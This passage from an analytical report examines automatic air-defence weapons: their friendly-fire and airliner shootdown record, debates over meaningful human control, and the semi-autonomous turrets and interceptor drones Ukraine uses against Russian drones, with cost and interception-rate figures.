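| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and also fitted a descending jet. | Automatic mode fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and picked up the jet. |
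| Procedure | The rules let the battery fire in self-defence. It had not loaded one set of friendly codes, and planners had routed aircraft without regard to Patriot's firing arcs. | Launchers on standby were the only brake on automatic fire. |
| People | Doctrine taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and they had little practice with false alarms. | The tactical director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode. |

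The Tornado column follows the Ministry of Defence's account, and the F/A-18 column follows Hawley's. The official account of the F/A-18 case is less detailed and somewhat different. A public summary, described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, blamed two batteries for mistaking the aircraft itself for a missile and soldiers for breaking launch procedures, but did not explain the mistake. If Hawley is right, the software was classifying interference, so a better classifier of real objects might not have helped.

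The Tornado case is closer to human confirmation than to automatic fire, since the crew had a minute and chose to launch. But they had almost nothing to check the software's label against. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the engagement would have been prevented if the aircraft's encrypted identification equipment had answered, and that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped. It also judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A fully automatic battery would have fired at least as early. A rule to hold fire until the last useful moment might have saved the aircraft, whether or not a person made the decision to fire, but it would leave less time for a second shot at a real missile.

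Neither error should have surprised the Army. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, yet the Army deployed the system without adding the warnings to the crews' training.

The nearest thing to a published error rate also comes from the 2003 war. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared those engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties. That is one false engagement per 20,500 sorties, though with only two events the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. It is not an error rate per track, because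 some sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. The Board thought that the batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. Even so, the war bore out the earlier calculation that a very low error rate still makes a large share of engagements wrong when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber targets.

The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. The Board also wanted more operator control, though it accepted that a heavy missile attack would need the largely automatic procedure. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since eight of the nine interceptions clearly worked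 and the ninth probably did.

### Guns that hit the wrong thing

In 1989 the USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell, and hit the bridge of the USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer. The radar was tracking a real object, and the software correctly computed that it was still approaching. The accident happened because the gun's targeting rule did not exclude a drone that had already been shot down, and because the exercise procedure left another ship in the line of fire.

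On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the British destroyer *Exeter* reported a likely incoming missile after somebody saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that misleads radar. The Phalanx, an automatic gun, on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. RallyPoint's *Missile attack on battleship USS Missouri* places the Phalanx's mistaken firing in an earlier engagement with a real missile that day, so the sequence is uncertain. In The War Zone's account, a person made the first error, then the chaff misled the Phalanx's sensor and met its software's conditions for firing. The ships' procedures had not prevented one ship's automatic gun from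 firing at another ship's decoys.

In 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* shot down an American A-6E aircraft that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected safely. The aircraft was flying past the ship at 700 feet and 340 knots, with the target about 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*. A Japanese official first suspected a mechanical fault, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, the inquiry blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported. The officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still in range. The radar and software worked as designed, since an approaching A-6E met the same criteria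 as a target. The only safeguard was the distance between the aircraft and its target, which protected the crew only if one person timed the order correctly.

The explanation of an October 2007 gun accident at Lohatla, a South African army training ground, also changed. A twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its sector while firing and killed nine soldiers. Early reports suggested a computer fault, and the accident is still a common example of a robot weapon out of control. But the official inquiry blamed a small pin that had sheared in the gun's turning mechanism. No sensor had picked out the soldiers as a target and no software fault was established, so the accident is poor evidence about automatic targeting. It does show why a site needs a physical stop that keeps a gun from pointing at the people there, whether a person or a computer aims it.

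Leaving the automatic mode off also has risks. In May 1987 two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for about an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it. Investigators first focused on the condition of the ship's Phalanx, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Pentagon officials would not discuss whether the crew had left the Phalanx in manual mode because it could not tell targets apart.

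### Airliners and the crews who fired at them

After the *Stark*, the US loosened its rules so that captains in the Gulf could fire earlier. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and sent warnings, which nobody answered, probably because the pilots were not listening on those channels. The crew told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis displays correctly showed it climbing. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the *Vincennes* fired, killing all 290 people aboard.

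Aegis may have contributed to the mistake. Bode and Watts recount that the system automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who asked about the old number could have received another aircraft's altitude. The frigate USS *Sides* had the same radar data through a link, and its captain held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a warplane.

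Whether software would have fired depends on the rule it followed. Software that required a descending track would have held fire, because the data showed the aircraft climbing. If the rule was to engage anything that approached quickly on a steady bearing, came from a military airfield and ignored warnings, the software would have killed the same people, perhaps sooner. The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had performed as designed but could not determine an aircraft's type. Software would have avoided the misread altitude and the stress of the gun battle, but it could have matched the *Sides* captain's judgement only if someone had already specified how an airliner behaves.

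On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was operating alone, apparently without its usual command vehicle and search radar. Experts cited by Bode and Watts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Software would probably have done no better, because the launcher had no link to civil air traffic data and more automation would not have supplied the missing flight plan. Nobody has established how automatically the launcher was working.

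On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. Its civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher and not realigned it properly, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. Software would have used the same false bearing. In automatic mode, a Tor targets every object that its identification radar does not recognise as friendly, and it can launch within about eight seconds. An airliner does not carry Iranian military codes, so unless someone had entered the civil flights, the automatic mode would probably have fired at this one and might have fired at others.

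Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 is the case that most resembles defending a site against drones. On 25 December 2024 it was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while air defences there were responding to Ukrainian drones. Missiles exploded close to the aircraft, which crossed the Caspian Sea with damaged controls and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that the missiles were Russian. The public record does not establish what the air defence crew saw or which mode they were using, so it is unclear whether software caused the mistake or might have prevented it. The case does show that an airliner can be in the same airspace as a drone raid. Speed alone is a poor way to tell them apart, because a long-range attack drone flies at around 50 metres per second and an airliner coming in to land at around 70.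 Closing the airport as soon as the drones appeared would have protected the passengers whichever mode the crew was using.

Armed forces have continued to shoot down their own aircraft, despite better equipment. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Its identification systems had been breaking down an average of 11 times a day, according to *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, Defense-Aerospace's account of the inquiry. A radar aircraft that could have provided a check was also having trouble. The Navy blamed both misidentification under pressure and the failing equipment. Software making the decision would have had no better identification data than the crew.

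Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences and reported that all six crew members had ejected safely. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles. If those reports are right, the mistake was made by a pilot rather than a ground battery, and the incident is not evidence about automatic batteries. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 had to eject over the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment reported in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after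 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

The four airliner shootdowns killed 802 people, while weapons firing in automatic mode have caused very few deaths. These totals are not directly comparable, because crews have handled most engagements near civil traffic and automatic modes have mostly run at sea or against missiles. The cases do suggest that software could have avoided the error on the *Vincennes*, where people misread correct data. It would probably have repeated the errors over Ukraine and Tehran, where the data were missing or wrong.

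### Bode and Watts on what is left for the operator

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined the *Vincennes*, Buk, Tor and Patriot failures in detail. They argue that decades of upgrades have left operators with a small but impossibly complex job. The software does the routine work, and the operator must recognise the rare case when it is wrong, sometimes within seconds. Human control can therefore become meaningless in practice even though a person is present. They also think that militaries now accept such control as normal without ever having debated it openly.

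Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the software's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of them. The crew had little training on false alarms, poor contact with headquarters and about a minute to act. Bode and Watts also object to the phrase "human error", which officials used after several of the shoot-downs, because it draws attention away from the system that made the operator likely to fail.

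The catalogue is better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how crews use them. Its response times come partly from manufacturers' publicity. Bode and Watts point out that rules of engagement are mostly secret, so it is unclear how often crews use a system's automatic mode, and they may seldom do so. Bode and Watts's case studies are all of failures, and nobody knows how often operators with an equally small role noticed a mistake and stopped it.

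Bode returned to the question in a paper published by HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague. It draws on her 2023 work on how norms about the use of force form through practice as well as public debate. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target, have raised the same problem. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, citing 2023 work by Bode and Watts, notes that people usually approve these munitions' attacks, though the weapons appear able to apply force without human intervention.

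War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws the opposite lesson from the same weapons. It argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes the result worse, and gives ship self-defence at superhuman speed as an example. This is hard to dispute for sea-skimming missiles, but Bode and Watts are more persuasive about aircraft. The *Vincennes* crew had about four minutes and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had about one, and both needed better information about the airspace more than speed.

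### Guns that watch a border

Sentry guns apply automatic defence on the ground, where the intruder is usually a person on foot. South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras and software that detects people, near its border with North Korea. Reports differ on whether it could fire by itself, but the manufacturer said that a soldier had to authorise firing. Few innocent people pass through the border area, which makes detection easier, but a person walking south may be a defector trying to surrender. Position and movement aren't enough to distinguish a defector from an attacker, so a mistake could kill someone who is surrendering.

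Israel put remotely operated guns on towers along the Gaza fence from about 2008. Soldiers in a control room watched the cameras, confirmed targets and fired the guns. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on towers, cameras and guns before its fighters came through the fence. The soldiers lost their view and their weapons at the same time. This was an example of the common failure described earlier, and software in the control room would have lost the same cameras and guns. Guns able to act on their own sensors might have kept firing if they had survived, but nobody could have seen whom they were shooting at.

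### How much of the record applies to small drones

Automatic air defence has worked best against threats that are hard to confuse with anything harmless. A Phalanx crew that set the lower speed limit at 100 metres per second would exclude every bird, car and hobby drone, most light aircraft and an airliner about to land. A defence against quadcopters must lower that limit to 20 metres per second or less, where it begins to pick up birds and lawful drones. The ballistic filter also fails against quadcopters because, while a rocket cannot change its landing point, a quadcopter can turn around at any moment. A track towards a fuel depot therefore shows only the drone's current heading.

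Drones also usually leave more time to respond than missiles do. A missile flying at 300 metres per second and detected at 10 kilometres arrives in 33 seconds, while a quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second and detected at 3 kilometres takes 150 seconds. The shortage of time that justified automatic fire against missiles therefore applies to drones mainly when a site detects them late or many arrive together. Large one-way attack drones fall between missiles and quadcopters. They are slow, but they are bigger than quadcopters and tend to fly steady courses, so in a closed wartime airspace their tracks may be distinctive enough for automatic fire.

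A ship's captain can also turn the automatic mode on when a missile is likely, warn other ships and aircraft away, and turn it off afterwards. A power station that relied on full autonomy would need it every night of the year, and part of the defended zone would lie over roads and houses. Its defenders would have to control their surroundings as closely as a captain does before they could cite the ships' safety record as evidence for their own system.

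Nobody can calculate that record accurately, because navies and armies rarely publish how often their weapons tracked something harmless and held fire. Bode and Watts cite sales of 850 Phalanx guns. If each had spent 100 hours a year in automatic mode for 30 years, the total would be 2.55 million hours, and two accidents would mean one in about 1.3 million hours. At one hour a year each, the rate would be one in about 13,000 hours. Both assumptions fit the public record. Details of known failures can also take a long time to come out. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 inquiry, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Some of the missing figures probably exist, since modern combat systems record much of what they track. A navy could publish the hours in automatic mode, the number of friendly and civil tracks within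 range, and how many of those tracks met the firing conditions, without revealing the conditions.

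## Drone defence in the wars since 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, no country had defended itself against thousands of attack drones a month. In November 2026 Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones at Ukraine, and Ukraine reported shooting down 82 per cent of them. Software now steers some of Ukraine's weapons through the last seconds of an interception, and a few for the whole flight. But in nearly every system whose workings are public, a person still chooses the target and orders the attack.

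### Attack numbers and interception rates

Most of the drones are Gerans, Russia's versions of the Iranian Shahed. The older models have propellers and fly at under 200 kilometres per hour. Newer ones with jet engines reach 500 to 600, according to *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Ukraine had been gaining an advantage in the spring, but the share of drones it intercepted fell once the jet drones arrived.

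That share has since recovered. President Zelensky put it at about 55 per cent for September, and Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, claimed that Ukraine was stopping at least 80 per cent by 6 December (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). About a third of the jets evaded interception in October (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). An analyst who writes as Owl Insight added up the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports for November (2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*). In one week late that month, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent, according to General Staff figures (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

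| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Shot down | Not shot down | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | About 55% | About 1,230 | President Zelensky |
| October | Not given | About 67% | Not given | Katola |
| November | 2,809 | 73% | 747 | Air Force, added up by Owl Insight |
| One week in late November | About 1,100 | 77% | 255 | General Staff, with a count in Vivdych |
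| Early December | Not given | At least 80% | Not given | Commander-in-chief |

Drapatyi also said that propeller drones were no longer a problem, because Ukraine intercepts 95 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the weather. The Air Force's reports give lower rates. Excluding jet drones, Owl Insight's November totals show that Ukraine shot down 3,222 of 3,612 drones, or 89 per cent. Vivdych's figure for the late November week is 91 per cent.

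Official totals for the same month can differ widely. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller drones and decoys and 2,688 jets, 7,143 in total. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a much lower total. Based on Owl Insight's figures, Russia launched about 5,980 drones that month, fewer than the ministry says were intercepted. Owl Insight tracks night raids, so daytime attacks and different definitions may explain part of the gap. The rise from 55 to 73 per cent is probably real, but a difference of a few points between two months means little.

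Russia publishes only the number of Ukrainian drones that it says it shot down, so nobody can calculate its interception rate. *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, adds up the defence ministry's reports and gets more than 122,000 drones from January through November, including 19,000 in October and 15,800 in November. The highest total for one night was 1,441. Owl Insight considers these figures heavily manipulated, because people in Russia keep posting videos of drones hitting their targets.

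Ukraine failed to shoot down 1,137 drones in November, or about 38 a night. Some drones that get through crash or miss their targets, and the wreckage of intercepted drones also does damage, so this figure is not a count of hits. Civilian deaths were 95 per cent higher in October 2026 than in October 2025, according to United Nations figures cited by Fenbert, though ballistic missiles caused some of the deaths.

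### Microphones, gun teams and turrets

Ukraine's cheapest sensors are microphones on poles. By mid-2024 it had nearly 10,000 of them, at a few hundred dollars each, according to General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe. Software compares the engine noise at several microphones, works out the drone's course and sends it to gun teams. However, sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 kilometres. In that time a propeller drone moves some 700 metres and a jet drone more than 2 kilometres, so crews need radar to locate a jet drone.

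The gun teams drive pickup trucks with machine guns or light cannon to places along the drone's route. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that faster drones have cut the crews' time to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The loss is tenfold, although a jet is only about three times as fast as a propeller drone, because identifying the drone and aiming take a fixed time that uses up most of the shorter flight. By the formula used earlier, a crew that detects a drone at 4 kilometres and needs 20 seconds for these tasks has 60 seconds to spare if the drone flies at 50 metres per second, but only about 7 if it flies at 150 metres per second.

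Ukraine has also reduced the number of gun teams, and Russia has responded by flying its drones low again, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*. Interceptor drones are harder to guide to a low target.

Automatic turrets now do some of the gunners' work in Kyiv. The best known, Sky Sentinel, carries a heavy machine gun and rotates 360 degrees. It must first distinguish a Shahed from a bird. Radar gives a rough position, a camera finds the drone, and software calculates its speed and path, allows for the wind and aims ahead of it. The mechanism has to be very precise. Its developers say in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* that a millimetre of play in a moving part can put shots tens of metres off at a distance.

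Air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat said that twelve turrets guarded Kyiv in early October 2026 and had already shot down some jet-powered drones. He had doubted that they could (Defense Express, *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*). He told AFP that the turrets reach only a little over a kilometre and need a suitable angle of approach (Ayobami, *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, 2026). The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) lists bad weather as another weakness.

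A turret's short range matters less near the site it protects. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer, explains in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that Ukraine places the turrets near critical infrastructure because attacking drones descend there, and some slow down to aim. But the wreckage then falls on the city. A damaged drone's warhead can explode at window height on its way down, and officials tell residents to stay behind interior walls while the turrets fire.

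Accounts differ on whether Sky Sentinel needs an order to fire. Its developers said it detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously", according to the Kyiv Post, and Ihnat said the turrets' software and cameras "eliminate the human factor". But UNITED24 Media describes an operator who monitors the system while it aims. Ukraine's official position is that it fields no weapon that can select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

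A jet drone flying at 150 metres per second covers the last kilometre to the turret in less than 7 seconds, and Kaza's volunteers needed at least 9 seconds to judge a track. An operator who waited until the drone was in range would therefore have too little time to judge it, but could approve the radar track half a minute earlier. The official position and the developers' description could both be true if the operator approves a track, or switches the turret on for a raid, and the gun then fires by itself.

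More than ten units at the front use a Ukrainian turret against drones steered through fibre-optic cables. Jamming has no effect on these drones, so the defender has to hit them. The turret's software finds the drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and the operator presses one button to confirm, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026).

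### Interceptor drones and the last seconds of flight

Interceptor drones became a major part of Ukraine's defence in 2026. Harasym and colleagues report that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Pilots flew most interceptors by video. Yuriy Kasianov, who used to lead a long-range drone team, told the Kyiv Independent that every interceptor needs an experienced operator, a team and a radar station. Cloud also hides targets from the camera.

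The jets are harder still to intercept. The Dancer, a fast new interceptor from the Ukrainian firm Yartura, flies at about 450 kilometres per hour, so it cannot catch a jet from behind and has to meet it on its path. Fighter aircraft shoot down many of the jets instead. Drapatyi credited F-16s with 40 per cent of the jets that Ukraine shoots down. If that share held through November, F-16 pilots shot down about 825 of the 2,062. Ukraine's improving results against jets are therefore due in good part to human pilots and are weak evidence for automation.

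Designers first automated the last seconds of an interceptor's flight, partly because jamming is worst then. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian manufacturers have begun to fit jammers to attack drones. Because signals weaken with the square of distance, an interceptor that closes from 1 kilometre to 100 metres receives 100 times as much power from the jammer, while the signal from a pilot 10 kilometres away hardly changes. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before impact. Attack drones had the same problem earlier, and Janes reported that Ukraine was using AI to let them finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected.

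Human reactions are also too slow in the last moments before impact. If the pilot takes a quarter of a second to respond and the video takes a tenth to arrive, an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour gains about 12 metres on a propeller drone in that time. A Shahed's wingspan is only 2.5 metres. When the interceptor meets a jet-powered drone head-on, the distance closes by more than 80 metres. Software on the interceptor reacts faster and doesn't need the radio link. It also takes over little of the pilot's judgement, since the pilot has already chosen the target.

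DroneXL (2026) describes how AI assists the pilot of the P1-SUN, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall. In a demonstration against a replica Shahed, the software detected the target long before the pilot could and marked it with a green square. The pilot ordered the system to follow it, let go of the controls and pressed a button for the final attack. SkyFall had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions because it could never fly enough replicas. By June 2026 the company had counted dozens of AI-assisted hits since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions in total, so pilots were still flying nearly all interceptions by hand.

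Yartura says that its Dancer interceptor attacks again after a miss. According to the firm's own text in sUAS News' *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026), the software calculates a new approach and the interceptor circles until it hits. The text includes no combat results. A second attack also raises a question about control, because the pilot may have lost the link by then and a different aircraft may be in front of the interceptor's camera.

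### The system that automates 95 per cent

In May 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups, announced that MaXon Systems, one of its companies, had automated 95 per cent of an interception. The company's interceptor had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. The table combines that account with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*.

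| Step | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Detect and track aircraft | The radar network, with the operator watching |
| Select the target | The operator |
| Order the engagement | The operator |
| Launch and fly to the target's area | Software |
| Recognise the drone and lock onto it | Software on the interceptor |
| Steer into it | Software, unless the operator cancels |

The ministry did not say what the 95 per cent is a share of. It might be flight time or the actions a pilot used to perform. Either way, the remaining 5 per cent includes the whole decision to use force. The arrangement is human confirmation followed by human supervision, and it resembles the design Grigoraș and Mușat proposed, in which a person decides early and the machine does the rest.

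One weakness is that the operator selects a radar track, but the interceptor attacks whatever its camera recognises when it arrives. These are the same object if only one drone is in the sky, but may differ if a friendly interceptor is chasing the same Shahed. Similarly, in 2003 a Patriot missile fired at a false missile track hit a US Navy jet. The operator can cancel the attack only if the video link still works and somebody is watching.

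Two months later the Ukrainian firm F-Drones presented LITAVR, a multi-rotor drone, as the world's first fully autonomous interceptor of its kind. It needs only coordinates from a radar to take off, catch up with the target and lock onto it. But RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів (відео)* explains that the operator still clicks "Start" to launch it and "Intercept" to confirm the kill. A few hundred metres from the target, the interceptor slows down and follows it until the second click.

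LITAVR gives the operator a better basis for the decision than MaXon's system does, since the second click comes after the camera has filmed the target up close. The delay is acceptable against a slow propeller drone, but an interceptor cannot trail a jet faster than itself. By July, F-Drones had only tested the system in the field and was planning combat trials.

SkyFall told reporters in June that it was testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. This would remove the human order to launch but not necessarily the order to strike, since an interceptor can wait near its target for approval. Launching early on an uncertain radar track also does little harm if the interceptor can return.

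Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in 2026 that about two years earlier ten drones had cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human approval. Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed this and that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. That ban is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own description of interceptors that identify and attack drones by themselves. It may apply only to some weapons, or Ukrainian forces may no longer follow it.

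Russia has similar weapons. Its Pantsir, a truck with guns and missiles, can run in an automatic mode, and guards at the 2025 Victory Day parade in Moscow carried Yolka, a small interceptor in a hand-held tube. By Russian accounts, a soldier chooses a target, points Yolka at it and launches, and the interceptor then homes in by itself. Russian reports of interceptions do not separate automatic engagements from the rest, so it is hard to judge from them how well either weapon works without its operator.

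The evidence for each function is uneven.

| Function without a person | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow a chosen drone and steer into it | Hits in combat, reported by SkyFall and Ukraine's ministry |
| Fly from the launcher to the target | Combat trials of MaXon's system near Kharkiv |
| Aim a gun at a fast drone | Turrets in service in Kyiv and at the front |
| Attack again after a miss | Claimed by Yartura |
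| Launch when radar detects a drone | Under test at SkyFall |
| Select a drone and fire with no order | Claimed for Sky Sentinel, contrary to official policy |

### Costs, decoys and crowded nights

The cheap interceptors have changed the economics of defence. A P1-SUN costs Ukrainian units about $1,000 and MaXon's interceptor about $3,500, according to DroneXL. Neither company has published a reliable hit rate. If one P1-SUN in ten hit its target, each interception would take $10,000 worth of interceptors. If half of MaXon's hit, it would take $7,000 worth. Pilots, radars and launch teams cost extra. A jet drone costs Russia $100,000 to $200,000, by the Ukrainian experts' estimates that UNITED24 Media cites, so the defender would spend less on interceptors than Russia spends on the jet, provided they can reach it. A short-range missile at $450,000, the lower end of the range given earlier,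 costs at least twice as much as the jet.

A Sky Sentinel turret costs about $150,000. Excluding ammunition, that is $3,000 per hit if it hits fifty drones and $75,000 if it hits two. The number of hits depends on how often Russia attacks within one or two kilometres of the turret. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets, which would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. That would be cheap protection for a power station that Russia attacks every week, but poor value for one it doesn't attack.

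Russia also sends decoys, chiefly foam-and-plywood Gerberas and a simpler type called Parodiya. They use up interceptors and operators' time, and they distort the statistics, because Ukraine's October list puts decoys and armed Shaheds in one total. If a defence faced 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, and shot down 50 of the armed drones and every decoy, its reported interception rate would be 90 per cent, although it stopped only 83 per cent of the armed drones. An automatic defence that could recognise decoys should sometimes let them pass, because they do no harm, but this would lower its reported rate.

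The largest raid of November involved 707 drones. DroneXL asks whether operators can keep approving targets one by one in a raid that size. Suppose 100 drones reach one city within an hour, flying an interceptor by hand takes ten minutes, and selecting a target and ordering the attack takes twenty seconds. The city would need 17 pilots to fly all the interceptors by hand. With MaXon's division of labour, one operator could order all 100 attacks in 33 minutes. If the same drones arrived within ten minutes, the city would need either 100 pilots or four operators.

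Most of the saving therefore comes from automating the flight, which a defence can do while a person still orders every attack. SkyFall's head of autonomy says that his company can build 50,000 interceptors a month but that Ukraine lacks trained pilots. That shortage is a good argument for MaXon's design, but a much weaker one for attacking without a person's order. The calculation assumes that operators can judge a track in twenty seconds and divide the targets among themselves without mistakes.

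Russia also keeps changing its drones. It has fitted infrared lamps to their tails to blind the interceptors' thermal cameras, and armed some of them with air-to-air missiles. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the jets. Software trained on videos from one winter may not recognise the drones used the next, and a defence without operators would depend even more on people updating it in time.

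### Israel, the Gulf and the Black Sea

Israel has reported much higher interception rates against drones from Iran, mainly because it has more time to respond. Iran launched more than 1,000 drones at Israel in June 2025, and the Israeli military reported that only one hit a building. A propeller drone needs over five hours to fly the 1,000 kilometres between the two countries, so pilots and radar crews have several chances to find it and shoot it down. Drones that came from nearby or along an unexpected route did more harm. In October 2024, Israeli forces lost track of a drone from Lebanon, which hit an army base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers.

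Three months earlier, a Houthi drone from Yemen had reached Tel Aviv and killed a man. The Israeli military said that operators had seen it but had not classed it as a threat, and blamed human error. Software with a rule to engage every unidentified aircraft from the sea might have stopped it, but would also have targeted a private plane whose pilot had forgotten to file a flight plan. With operators still making the decisions, an alarm that required a second check before they could dismiss an unidentified track might also have been enough.

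In the war that began in February 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf states with large numbers of Shahed drones. The Gulf states, the United States and Israel used hundreds of expensive missiles against the drones, according to DroneXL. Several Gulf governments then turned to Ukraine for its cheap interceptors, which Ukraine offered without AI. The United Arab Emirates reported on 1 March that it had detected 541 drones and shot down 506, or 94 per cent. The other 35 fell inside the country.

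At about that time, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and cloud services failed for customers across the region. A national defence that stops 94 per cent of drones can therefore still fail to protect a particular civil site. Such a site could add its own turrets or interceptors as a last layer, but it stands among roads, offices and flight paths, where falling wreckage and false engagements matter far more than over a front line. Amazon's customers could also reduce their losses by keeping copies of their systems in another country. Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in the same war, as described earlier, so crowded skies endangered friendly pilots even with people in charge.

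At sea, Ukraine has used uncrewed boats to sink several Russian warships, including the missile corvette *Ivanovets* in February 2024. Operators steered the boats by video over satellite links while Russian sailors fired at them with machine guns and cannon, often at night and at short range. Russia then moved much of its fleet east from Sevastopol, closed harbours with floating barriers and sent helicopters to hunt the boats. Ukraine put anti-aircraft missiles on some boats and reported shooting down a helicopter on the last day of 2024. A port that detects a boat 5 kilometres away, approaching at 20 metres per second, has about four minutes to respond, but radar may miss the boat's low hull among the waves. With a floating barrier, a port also does not have to distinguish attacking boats from yachts. Russia's defences relied on crews and barriers, so they did not test an automatic defence.

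### Friendly drones and mistakes that nobody counts

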